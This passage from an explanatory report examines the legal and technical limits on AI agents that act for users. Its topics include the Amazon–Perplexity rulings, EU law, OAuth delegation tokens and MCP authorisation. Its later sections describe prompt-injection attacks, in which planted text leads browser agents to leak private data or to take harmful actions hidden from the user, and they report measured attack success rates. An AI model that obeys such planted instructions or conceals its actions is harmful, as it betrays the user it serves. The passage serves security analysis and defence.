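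The court's treatment of the California law is less persuasive. That law defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer, and Perplexity's instructions arguably do cause input to Amazon's computers. The judges replied that the California law also depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and they again concluded that this person was the user.

They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Customers who got a poor price through the assistant would blame the assistant, which they had chosen, and Amazon offered only limited evidence of security risks.

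In the August ruling, the judges did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a service's refusal. They didn't need to, because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left other claims open. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies when the agent provider itself accesses the service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the judges left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reports. A dispute about the facts could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on a technical description that has not been tested at trial.

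At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the August reasoning, because an employee who operates Comet on Amazon for Perplexity is also a user, and Perplexity may be liable for what the employee does. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), the judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon still has to prove.

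### How other agents might fare

Ana's agent could run in a browser on its provider's servers instead of on her laptop. Those servers would contact the airline directly, and the provider would look much more like Power. If the airline had told the provider to stop, Ana's permission probably wouldn't help. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both call this design riskier, even though Ana makes the same request and gets the same seat. WSGR advises agent companies not to connect their own systems directly to the websites their tools visit. Companies that follow this advice will move agents onto users' devices, where a service finds them hardest to tell from people.

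Suppose Ana has told an agent on her laptop to buy a seat if the fare falls below €200, and it does so at three in the morning while she sleeps. The hour shouldn't matter much, since someone who schedules an email still sends it. How much the agent decides for itself could matter more, because Cooley reads the ruling as leaving room for a different result with a more autonomous agent. But it isn't obvious who would be liable if, for example, the agent opened an account with a second airline unasked. Ana wouldn't have controlled that decision, and her provider might not have either. The act also requires intentional access, and at the appeal hearing Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If an agent acts on its own initiative, it might turn out that nobody intentionally accessed the site.

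The agent may also need Ana's password. If she keeps it on her laptop and the agent fills it in there, the agent resembles a password manager. If the provider stores it and signs in from its own servers, the facts are close to those in *Power Ventures*. A provider could also store the password but send it to her laptop whenever the agent needs it. The August reasoning still favours that provider, since only the laptop contacts the airline. But Judge Tung's comparison with a key fits better, because the provider could now sign in without her.

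None of this matters much when an agent connects with an OAuth token, because the service has agreed to the connection and can revoke it. If a service revoked a provider's token and the provider returned through its own remote browser, the provider would be in a far worse legal position than if it had never asked for access.

The law professor Eric Goldman, whose comments appear with McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine closely what each provider does to help its users. The provider becomes the one who acts at some point that nobody has yet defined. He warns that this could lead to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

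### The Muse block and the turn to contract

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a popup, which Constantin quotes: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The popup also stated that customers had agreed to those conditions.

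The appeals court judges wrote in a footnote that their decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, which is the power Amazon was using. The August ruling was a victory for Perplexity, but it makes a contract argument against Perplexity's users easier in one respect. If the customer is the one who enters Amazon, the customer also breaks the terms by bringing an agent.

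Meta and Amazon also disagree about whether Muse captures passwords. Under the August reasoning, the location of the machine that contacts Amazon would matter more than whether Meta can read a stored password. If Meta's servers make the connection, Amazon's request to stay out could have the same legal effect as Facebook's letter to Power.

A shop has little to gain from suing its customers, but it can close their accounts. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts in the Comet dispute and then reversed the decision, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Closing an account can hurt a customer more than the agent hurt the shop, especially if she loses her order history or digital purchases.

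The same article describes how a provider might be held liable for its users' violations. When Ryanair sued Booking Holdings over the scraping of its ticketing portal, the court held that someone who directs, induces or controls another person's CFAA violation may be liable for it. If Amazon withdrew a customer's permission and Comet kept shopping in her account, Amazon might argue that Perplexity had induced a violation. Amazon would first have to show that the customer committed one, and the August ruling gives judges reason to resist that conclusion. It would also have to prove its loss. A jury found against Booking in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved the required $5,000 in losses.

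Contract terms sometimes bind a company directly. In 2021 a federal court in Texas ordered the travel site Kiwi.com to stop scraping Southwest Airlines' fares and selling its tickets, because Kiwi had continued after learning that Southwest's terms forbade this. Without such an agreement, a service can allege tortious interference, meaning that the provider wrongfully caused the service's customers to break their own agreements with it. WSGR lists this claim among those the appeals court didn't address.

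Goldman sees a drawback in relying on terms of service, since people could incur liability just by visiting websites whose terms they haven't read. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a service that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon has. The objection about unread terms is weaker when a popup tells the customer what she is doing wrong. But a clear notice doesn't make a restriction reasonable, and shops rarely have to justify their restrictions under contract law.

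A platform can block agents by technical means without suing. The August ruling stopped Amazon from using the injunction against Perplexity, but it does not require Amazon to admit Comet. Current US law gives agents no general right of entry like the one the AI AGENT Act would create on large platforms. An agent provider that gets around a block may also face a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing certain technical protections for copyrighted works, though WSGR treats that as an open question too.

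Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's property, applies more readily to heavy traffic than to unwanted customers. The California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the owner of a computer system must show damage to the system or interference with how it works, and that an unwelcome message isn't enough. One agent changing one booking does neither, but a service might succeed against a provider whose agents together slow its servers.

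Trademark law has a smaller role. An airline could sue a provider for using the airline's name or logo in a way that makes customers think the airline runs or endorses the agent. The provider may generally name the airline to explain where its agent works. A provider that labels its agent honestly should face little risk from this claim.

### What European law requires

No EU law gives Ana's agent a general right to act on her accounts, but several require certain companies to give access to part of what they hold. The starting point on hacking is also more favourable to users. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentional access without right, where the intruder breaches a security measure. Under its recitals, breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability.

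Those terms can still bind the user as a contract. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a website that compared fares using Ryanair's data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database directive doesn't prevent a company from limiting by contract how others use a database if neither copyright nor the special EU database right protects it. A European airline can therefore ban automated access in its conditions, subject to national contract law and consumer protection.

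The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and third parties they authorise, free, continuous, real-time access to the data the users provided or generated on the service. The Commission has designated Amazon's marketplace and Booking.com. Ana's agent provider could therefore ask on her behalf for her Amazon order history or her Booking.com reservations, but the article doesn't require either company to let an agent buy or change anything. It also may not help with her mail, because in 2023 the Commission decided not to designate Gmail and Outlook.com, although both met the numerical thresholds.

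Two other duties in the act are narrower than they sound. Article 6(7) requires the owners of designated operating systems to share features with competing software and devices, which could help an agent work on Ana's phone but wouldn't give it access to the airline's booking system. Article 7 requires designated messaging services to connect with competing messaging services that request it, so it doesn't entitle a user's agent to operate her account.

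The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, watches and household appliances. A user can ask the company holding the data to share it with any third party except a gatekeeper. The recipient may use the data only for the purposes agreed with her, and may not exploit gaps in the holder's technical protection to get it. Ana's agent provider could receive data from her car under these rules, but not her airline booking. The act also makes it easier to switch between cloud providers, which matters more to the companies that run agents than to the people who use them.

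Payment law comes closest to granting a right to act for a customer, because PSD2, the directive behind Britain's open banking rules, lets licensed firms start payments for customers who agree. A bank can refuse these firms access only for objectively justified and documented reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. These rules apply whether or not the firm uses AI. An unlicensed agent provider can't claim the right, though it could work through a licensed firm.

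Even a licensed firm usually needs Ana to approve the payment. PSD2 requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, and for online payments the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. Her agent could fill in everything and wait for her to confirm on her phone. Exceptions include some payments of up to €30 and payments to payees on a list she has approved, and her agent could make these without waking her. If the agent types her card number into the airline's page instead, it isn't using the right of access to her bank account, although her bank may still ask her to confirm.

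In November 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a regulation to replace much of PSD2. The regulation would require banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see which firms have access to their accounts and withdraw that access.

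## Whether permission stays narrow as it passes between services

Ana wants to set one limit for her whole trip. Her agent may pay one airline up to €300 within the next two hours, then let the hotel's agent change one booking. The dashboard in the proposed EU payments regulation would help only with her bank. The mail company, the airline and the hotel each grant permission separately. Whether her agent stays within her limit depends on which restrictions each company's permissions can include, and on what happens to those restrictions when one party passes permission to another.

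### Why agents end up with broad permission

OAuth suits an application whose developers know in advance what it will do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar application that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The application makes the same kind of request every time, so the user can approve a short list of scopes once.

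When Ana gives her consent, it isn't yet clear whether her agent will have to change the old booking, cancel it or buy a ticket elsewhere. The agent's provider can request every scope the agent might need in advance, or ask her each time the agent needs another. Asking each time soon becomes impractical. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of API calls within seconds. Someone who had to approve each call would soon stop reading the requests. But approving everything in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

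The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends least privilege, but some of its rules work against it. If a server doesn't name the scopes that a request needs, the client is supposed to request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but each service writes its own. When the client later requests more access, it keeps its old scopes, and the specification describes no step for giving up a scope when a job is finished. Ana's agent could therefore start with permission to search for flights, gain permission to change bookings, and keep both until its access expires.

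South's OpenID Foundation paper suggests several ways to reduce the number of prompts. A user could set a budget in advance, or approve an intention such as "book my travel", which software would translate into specific permissions. A service could allow routine actions and ask only about unusual ones. An existing OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets an agent request approval on the user's phone and keep working on other things while it waits. Someone still has to decide which actions are unusual, and the airline has to offer permissions that fit the intention.

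### Acting as Ana or acting for her

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates a user, Ana, presents a token that identifies only her, so the service can't distinguish the agent from Ana. Under delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the agent and shows that the agent is acting for her.

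An agent that works in Ana's signed-in browser has no token of its own and impersonates her. South warns that such agents bypass the permission checks companies build into their APIs.

An agent acting by delegation is visible to the service, but its permission can still be broad. A token could name Ana's agent and let it do anything in her account. Impersonation can be narrow, since Jones and colleagues allow for it to be limited in scope or time, or to work only once. An airline that wants to treat agents differently from people needs to see the agent, whereas Ana's €300 limit requires narrow permission. In the browser session, the airline can't see the agent and the agent's permission isn't narrow.

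### A token for the airline

Suppose Ana approves the purchase at 14:00 UTC on 2 December 2026, and the airline issues its tokens in a readable format, JSON Web Token. The contents might look like this, with short names in place of the web addresses that real tokens often use:

```json
{"iss": "airline-login",
 "aud": "airline-server",
 "sub": "ana",
 "act": {"sub": "ana-travel-agent"},
 "scope": "bookings:write",
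 "iat": 1796220000,
 "exp": 1796227200}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and `aud` names the server that should accept it. The `sub` field identifies Ana, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. An ordinary OAuth token may instead name the application in a `client_id` field. The last two numbers are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 7,200 seconds apart, so the token lasts two hours.

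| Ana's limit | Where the token could state it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only this airline | `aud` | The authorization server may not support tokens tied to one service |
| Two hours | `exp` | The airline chooses the lifetime and may allow renewal |
| Only buying a ticket | `scope` | The airline may have one scope for buying, changing and cancelling |
| Up to €300 | No field in the basic grant | The airline would have to define and enforce a price limit |
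| One ticket | No field in the basic grant | The airline would have to count purchases |

MCP ties each token to one server, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the benefit depends on the authorization server's support. MCP recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't require them. A client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking Ana again, so even if a token expires in two hours, access won't necessarily end then.

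OAuth can carry a price limit if the parties use an extension from 2023 called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). It adds a structured description of what the client may do. The airline could define one like this:

```json
{"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "flight_purchase",
   "max_total": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "300.00"},
   "max_tickets": 1}]}
```

The extension standardises the container and a few common fields, but each service or industry has to define the rest. The type and limits in this example are invented, so another airline wouldn't recognise them. The extension also isn't among the standards that Model Context Protocol lists as the basis of its authorisation rules, so Ana's agent can't assume that an airline's MCP server supports it.

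Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is specific to purchases. As South describes it, Ana would sign an "intent mandate" that records her instruction. Once the agent had found a flight, she would approve that purchase by signing a "cart mandate". She could also authorise the agent in advance to produce the cart mandate for her, provided the purchase exactly met her conditions. These mandates would give the airline and the payment company evidence of the €300 limit, but only if they supported the protocol and checked the mandates.

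None of these methods lets an airline enforce the "one airline" limit. If Ana's agent holds a €300 permission at each of two airlines, it could spend €600, and each airline would see a purchase within the limit. A payment card restricted to a single charge of up to €300 would work better, because both charges would go through the same bank, which could refuse the second. But the bank wouldn't know whether the ticket was for the right day.

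### Passing permission to the hotel's agent

Now suppose the hotel keeps its reservations in another company's system. Ana's agent asks the hotel's agent to move her stay and gives it a token to show that she agreed. The hotel's agent needs a different token for the reservation system. MCP likewise requires a separate token whenever a server calls another company's API.

Token exchange provides a way to get this new token:

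1. The hotel's agent sends an authorization server the token that represents Ana, together with one that identifies the hotel's agent itself.
2. It can name the reservation system as the target and state which scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and applies its own policy. Ana's token may contain a `may_act` field naming a party that is allowed to act for her.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for the reservation system.

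The result might contain the following, with an expiry time five minutes after the exchange at 15:00:

```json
{"iss": "hotel-login",
 "aud": "reservation-system",
 "sub": "ana",
 "act": {"sub": "hotel-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "ana-travel-agent"}},
 "scope": "bookings:write",
 "exp": 1796223900}
```

The outer `act` entry names the hotel's agent, which is making the request, and the entry nested inside it names Ana's agent, which acted earlier. If the hotel's agent passed the job on again, the next exchange could add another layer. If the hotel's agent had sent only Ana's token in step 1, the exchange would have produced impersonation, and the reservation system would have received a token that named only Ana. Even when a client sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new one names both parties.

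Jones and colleagues restrict how a service may use this record. When deciding whether to allow a request, the service must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors "are informational only". If the reservation company learns that criminals have taken over the provider of Ana's agent, it can see the provider's agent in the token and record its name, but under this rule it can't refuse the request because of that agent. The authorization server could have refused to issue the token, but it may not have known about the attack.

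The standard also doesn't require the new token to permit less than the old one. Jones and colleagues recommend limited scopes and lifetimes to reduce abuse, but whether an authorization server narrows the permission depends on its policy. A careless request can also make the new token broader than intended. A client that requests two scopes at three services is asking for all six combinations, even if it needs only one.

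In this example, `bookings:write` may cover every reservation Ana has with the hotel. The hotel could create a narrower scope for a single reservation, such as `bookings:write:H512`, but Ana's agent would have to learn the hotel's format, and the reservation company would have to enforce the scope. The standard doesn't require other hotels to use the same format.

### Permissions that can only shrink

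Some token designs prevent a recipient from removing a restriction. One is the macaroon, which researchers introduced in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can narrow its permissions without contacting the issuer, whereas token exchange needs an authorization server for each new token.

Suppose the reservation system has a secret key, *K*, and issues a macaroon with the identifier "ana-482". It calculates a signature with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key:

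*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "ana-482")

Ana's agent receives the identifier and *s*₀. Before passing the macaroon to the hotel's agent, it adds two restrictions and uses each signature as the key for the next:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "booking = H512")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 16:00")

The hotel's agent gets the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. It presents them to the reservation system, which has *K* and can repeat the calculation. If the result matches *s*₂ and the request meets both restrictions, the system makes the change. The hotel's agent could add a third restriction by using *s*₂ as a key. It would need *s*₁ to remove the time limit, and it can't work out *s*₁ from *s*₂.

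This guarantee applies only once someone adds a restriction. If Ana's agent forwards the original macaroon, the hotel's agent gets everything the macaroon allows. The airline also can't verify the reservation system's macaroon, because it doesn't have *K*. A related design called Biscuits uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token, though it still has to understand the restrictions. South writes that people are still working out how to fit such tokens into existing web standards and how to revoke them when nobody contacts the issuer.

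### Expiry and revocation

Suppose the hotel's agent exchanges Ana's token at 14:15 for one that lasts an hour. If Ana revokes her own agent's access at 14:20, the hotel's agent may still be able to use its token for another 55 minutes. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Some systems may pass on news of a revocation, but the standard doesn't require it.

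In one of their examples, the new token lasts only a minute. That would nearly solve Ana's problem, but an agent that needed access throughout a two-hour task might have to obtain 120 tokens instead of two. Software can also perform many operations in a minute, so South's OpenID Foundation paper suggests limiting how many an agent may perform. A permission that allows exactly one booking change would protect Ana better than a short expiry time, as long as the reservation system keeps count.

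South calls revocation across a chain of agents a "largely unsolved" problem. If an agent has narrowed a macaroon and passed it on, the issuer may not know the new version exists. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify each other of security events, including withdrawn access, in near real time. It could carry Ana's revocation from her agent provider to the hotel and then to the reservation company, but only if each of them had connected its systems for this purpose.

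### The user, agent and delegation tokens

South and colleagues propose three credentials that would let a service check more of Ana's instructions itself. The credentials build on OpenID Connect, the standard websites use to let people sign in with, for example, a Google account. The user would first register the agent with the OpenID provider, the company that handles the sign-in, though an agent provider could do this automatically.

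| Credential | What it contains | Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the user, signed by the OpenID provider | This is Ana |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities and known limits | This is her travel agent software, registered to her |
| Delegation token | References to the other two credentials, the permission granted and the conditions for its validity, signed by the user | Spend up to €300 with one airline by 16:00, then move booking H512 by one night |

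The airline would check that the delegation token referred to a valid user and agent, then compare the request with Ana's limits. The token could also give the airline one address for checking whether she had revoked it and another for recording what the agent did.

Under ordinary OAuth, Ana chooses from permissions that the airline has defined. Here she would write the limit herself and could show the same one to the airline and the hotel. However, a signed statement doesn't record how much has already been spent. If her agent showed it to two airlines at almost the same moment, both could accept a €300 purchase in good faith. South and colleagues also acknowledge that when an outside service has to apply the restrictions, the system is only as reliable as that service.

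Ana's limit would have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. South and colleagues distinguish restrictions on tasks ("find me a suitable flight") from restrictions on resources ("use this account and this booking"). They recommend using resource restrictions as the foundation, because a program can check them without interpreting language. A language model could translate Ana's instructions into a formal policy for her to review, but she might miss a mistake in it, and an attacker might manipulate the model into writing a broader policy.

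They suggest a similar check when one agent hands work to another. The hotel's agent would restate its permission in structured form, for example "change H512 only, one night later", and Ana or her agent would approve that wording before the work began. This could catch an honest misunderstanding, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest hotel agent from agreeing to the wording and then changing something else, unless the reservation system enforced the same limit.

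The proposal also has drawbacks for convenience and privacy. Ana might have to sign in separately for each service, as she would when adding several accounts to a new email program. Her OpenID provider could learn which services her agents visit. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, but both would take extra work to deploy.

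### Authorisation in MCP and A2A

MCP's rules protect each connection fairly well. Besides the rules on tokens, Model Context Protocol (2026) now forbids a client from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. If an MCP server relays requests to another company under a single fixed identity, it must ask for the user's consent for each newly registered client. But the core specification has no common way to carry a limit such as €300 from the airline's connection to the next one. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July 2026 changes as refinements that add no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

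Developers don't always follow these rules. *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, a design record for an MCP server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, reports that the server had been forwarding its own tokens to Nextcloud. The developers planned to replace this with either token exchange or, by default, a token that names both the MCP server and Nextcloud as recipients. Anyone who steals that token can use it at both services, so it gives broader access than either of two separate tokens would.

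The security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in 2025 and reported that 53% relied on long-lived keys, while only 8.5% used OAuth. This suggests that many agents use keys that last much longer than any one task and don't identify who is acting for whom. Astrix sells products for managing such keys, so it has an interest in the problem. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so servers that don't use OAuth aren't necessarily breaking the rules.

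A2A leaves more to the companies involved. Under the 2025 edition of the A2A specification, an agent that needs another credential can pause the task. The calling agent then obtains the credential outside A2A and sends it in a later message. The receiving agent's server decides what to allow.

Version 1.0 still lets an agent pause a task in this way, and the request can pass back through a chain of agents to someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has a reason to stress this gap, because it offers its own identity software to fill it, but the gap does matter in Ana's case. If the hotel's agent pauses to ask for permission to charge a fee and Ana says yes, A2A doesn't define whether she has approved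 one fee or all future ones.

The way companies implement these pauses can spread permission further. Documentation from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, describes an add-on for A2A version 0.3.0 that looks for the extra access token inside the message to the other agent. If Ana's agent sent a token for her payment account this way, the hotel's agent would hold it too. Common OAuth tokens work for whoever has them, so the token's scope and expiry would be the main protection. Google Cloud also documents API keys as one way to authenticate under A2A. An API key is a secret string that doesn't have to include Ana's name, the booking or an expiry time.

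### Permission across organisations

South's OpenID Foundation paper finds that OAuth works well within a trust domain, where one authority manages sign-in and permissions. Within a company, for example, an employee's agent can use the sales database, project software and documents under the same policy. It also finds significant gaps when agents act across organisations, work for long periods without the user or pass tasks to each other.

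The paper gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, none of which can grant access on another's behalf. If the customer has an account at each, the agent can ask each for permission separately, as Ana's agent does with her mail and her airline. Access is harder to arrange when the investment platform must accept authority that the customer granted at the bank. For this, the paper points to an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft called *Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, which uses token exchange to carry the identities of the user and the client from one organisation to the next. The receiving organisation must trust the one that vouches for them. A hotel and its reservation supplier could establish that trust in their contract, but an airline and a small hotel that have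 never dealt with each other have no such basis for it.

Two other drafts cover how to prove who took part in a chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards lack a consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, and proposes one. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of the nested `act` record by defining six ways for organisations to preserve and check the chain, some of which reveal only part of it. With these, the reservation system could verify that the request had come through Ana's agent, but not that she had agreed to change only one booking.

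Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and neither is a standard. The McGuinness draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless its author renewed it, and the June version by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing standards to agents, and sets no requirements.

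## Whether joining services creates risks that no single service can contain

Even if every company could check what Ana had allowed at its own service, her agent could still combine those permissions in a way she never wanted. She has allowed it to read her mail and to write to the hotel. If it copies a message from her doctor into its note to the hotel, each company sees only a request that its token permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, likewise says that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

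### The cautious view

Willison (2025) warns users in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* never to give one agent three abilities at once: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger could have written, and a way to send information out. Each ability is reasonable on its own, and an email assistant needs all three.

The danger comes from prompt injection, a term coined by the software developer Willison. A language model receives the user's request, her mail and any web page as one long sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish her instructions from those in the other text. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the agent may follow it as if Ana had written it. When the agent works across several services, it can receive the instruction through one, take private data from a second and send that data out through a third.

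Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people found this flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left the product. Such fixes don't help a user who connects tools from different companies, because the mail company can't close a route through the hotel's service. The routes are also hard to list, since even a request to load an image can carry stolen information in the image's web address.

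Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes, so the rule also covers harm that involves no data theft. For example, a planted hotel review could persuade Ana's agent to spend her money on the wrong hotel.

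*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion by a different argument. They contend that risks to people grow as users give up control, partly because operations that seem safe individually can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent given access to a bank account for shopping could also empty the account. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. An agent that chooses among tools its developers supplied is one step lower on their scale, and they accept such agents if people keep some control. Their argument therefore supports limiting Ana's agent, not banning it.

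The cautious view rests on what an attacker could do. Most of the cases Willison describes are flaws that researchers reported, and neither he nor Meta estimates how many users have lost data or money to such attacks.

### Twenty flows between five services

Suppose Ana's agent can read from and write to her mail, calendar, airline, payment account and hotel. It can carry information from any of the five services to any of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 directed flows. Ana approved at most ten permissions, to read and to write at each service, and saw no consent screen for any of the flows. A sixth service would add two permissions and ten flows.

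Her trip needs only four of these 20. The booking reference goes from her mail to the airline, her arrival deadline from the calendar to the airline, the fare from the airline to the payment account, and the new date from the airline to the hotel.

The count exaggerates the danger, since many flows are harmless, such as copying a flight time into Ana's own calendar. The dangerous flows move private information to places where other people can read it. Ana could also have moved information along all 20 routes by hand, but she would have noticed what she was copying.

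Agents can leak private information even when no one attacks them. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes an agent that infers a user's health from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated tool. The brief also notes that small errors spread. If one tool misreads a time zone, every later step repeats the mistake.

A service can contain part of this risk. Ana's mail company could hide password-reset messages from all agents, which would keep those messages out of all four flows from her mailbox. But it can't let a booking reference go to the airline but not to the hotel, because it doesn't see where the agent sends what it has read.

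### Leaks between websites

Ordinary browsers defend against such flows with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data from another, although a person can still copy and paste between them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that this protection largely fails when an agent controls the browser, because the agent remembers what it read on the first site and can type it into the second.

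In their main test, the agent first did an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as an inbox or an airline account. It then went to a second page, where the researchers had planted a request for that information. They used ten kinds of private page, five kinds of destination, five browsers and six models. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data. Nearly all the pages were synthetic, so no real person's data was at risk.

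The results for BrowserOS, an open-source agent browser, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show how much depends on the attacker's effort. These are the shares of runs in which private data ended up on an imitation Reddit page:

| Private data from | Text written by hand | Text refined automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 11% | 43% |
| Calendar | 26% | 73% |
| Email | 28% | 68% |

When the destination was an imitation Google Form, the same browser leaked data from all three sources every time, even with the handwritten text. OpenAI's own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, leaked in 99 of 150 runs across all combinations. The researchers had to operate the commercial browsers by hand and ran each combination only three times, so the total is more informative than the result for any one combination.

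Without planted text, agents that visited the two pages one after the other leaked nothing. But when the private page was embedded in the destination page and the user asked for a summary, BrowserOS copied private data into the destination in every run, even without an attack. A careless request on an honest website can therefore be enough to leak data, though only in that layout.

### How often attacks succeed

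Those percentages assume that the agent meets a prepared trap immediately after handling private data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often attackers succeed while they are still searching for a method that works. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

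In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Harmful actions were more common than successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice the headline success rate for attacks on it.

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they can try more than once. Participants eventually found at least one attack that worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, so an attacker could develop a method against one agent and use it on many.

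Both of those models have successors. In a rerun of successful attacks from the competition, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor. But the browsers that Wang and colleagues tested used newer models, from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 generation, and still leaked often.

Published defences can look better than they are if researchers test them only on old attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) makes this criticism of fixed attack collections. A November study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), gives an example using a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. With warnings added to the agent's instructions, pop-ups from an earlier benchmark succeeded in 35–38% of runs, while the study's own malicious pages succeeded in about 92%. Larger commercial models may resist better, so the gap between the two figures matters more than their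 level.

### Weaknesses in MCP software

An attacker can also target the software that connects agents to services. Kumar and colleagues ran automated code scanners on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python and found at least one known type of security weakness in 191 of them (86%). They didn't attack the servers, so some of these weaknesses may not be exploitable. They worry that when an agent chains tools together, an ordinary programming flaw can have effects beyond the server that contains it.

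The official development kits, which programmers use to build such servers, have gaps too. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 rules in a 2025 version of MCP and found that only 21.5% were mandatory in all circumstances. The kits leave out many of the others. In one case, the Python kit didn't send the notice that a server was supposed to give when its list of tools changed. A malicious server could rewrite a tool's description, and the model would read text that no one had reviewed.

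The researchers reported 1,265 potential risks across ten kits. This number should be treated with caution, because their method classed all but five of the 1,270 omitted rules it found as exploitable, which suggests that it filtered out very little. The maintainers' response is better evidence, since they acknowledged 20 of the 26 problems reported to them.

### The Drift breach

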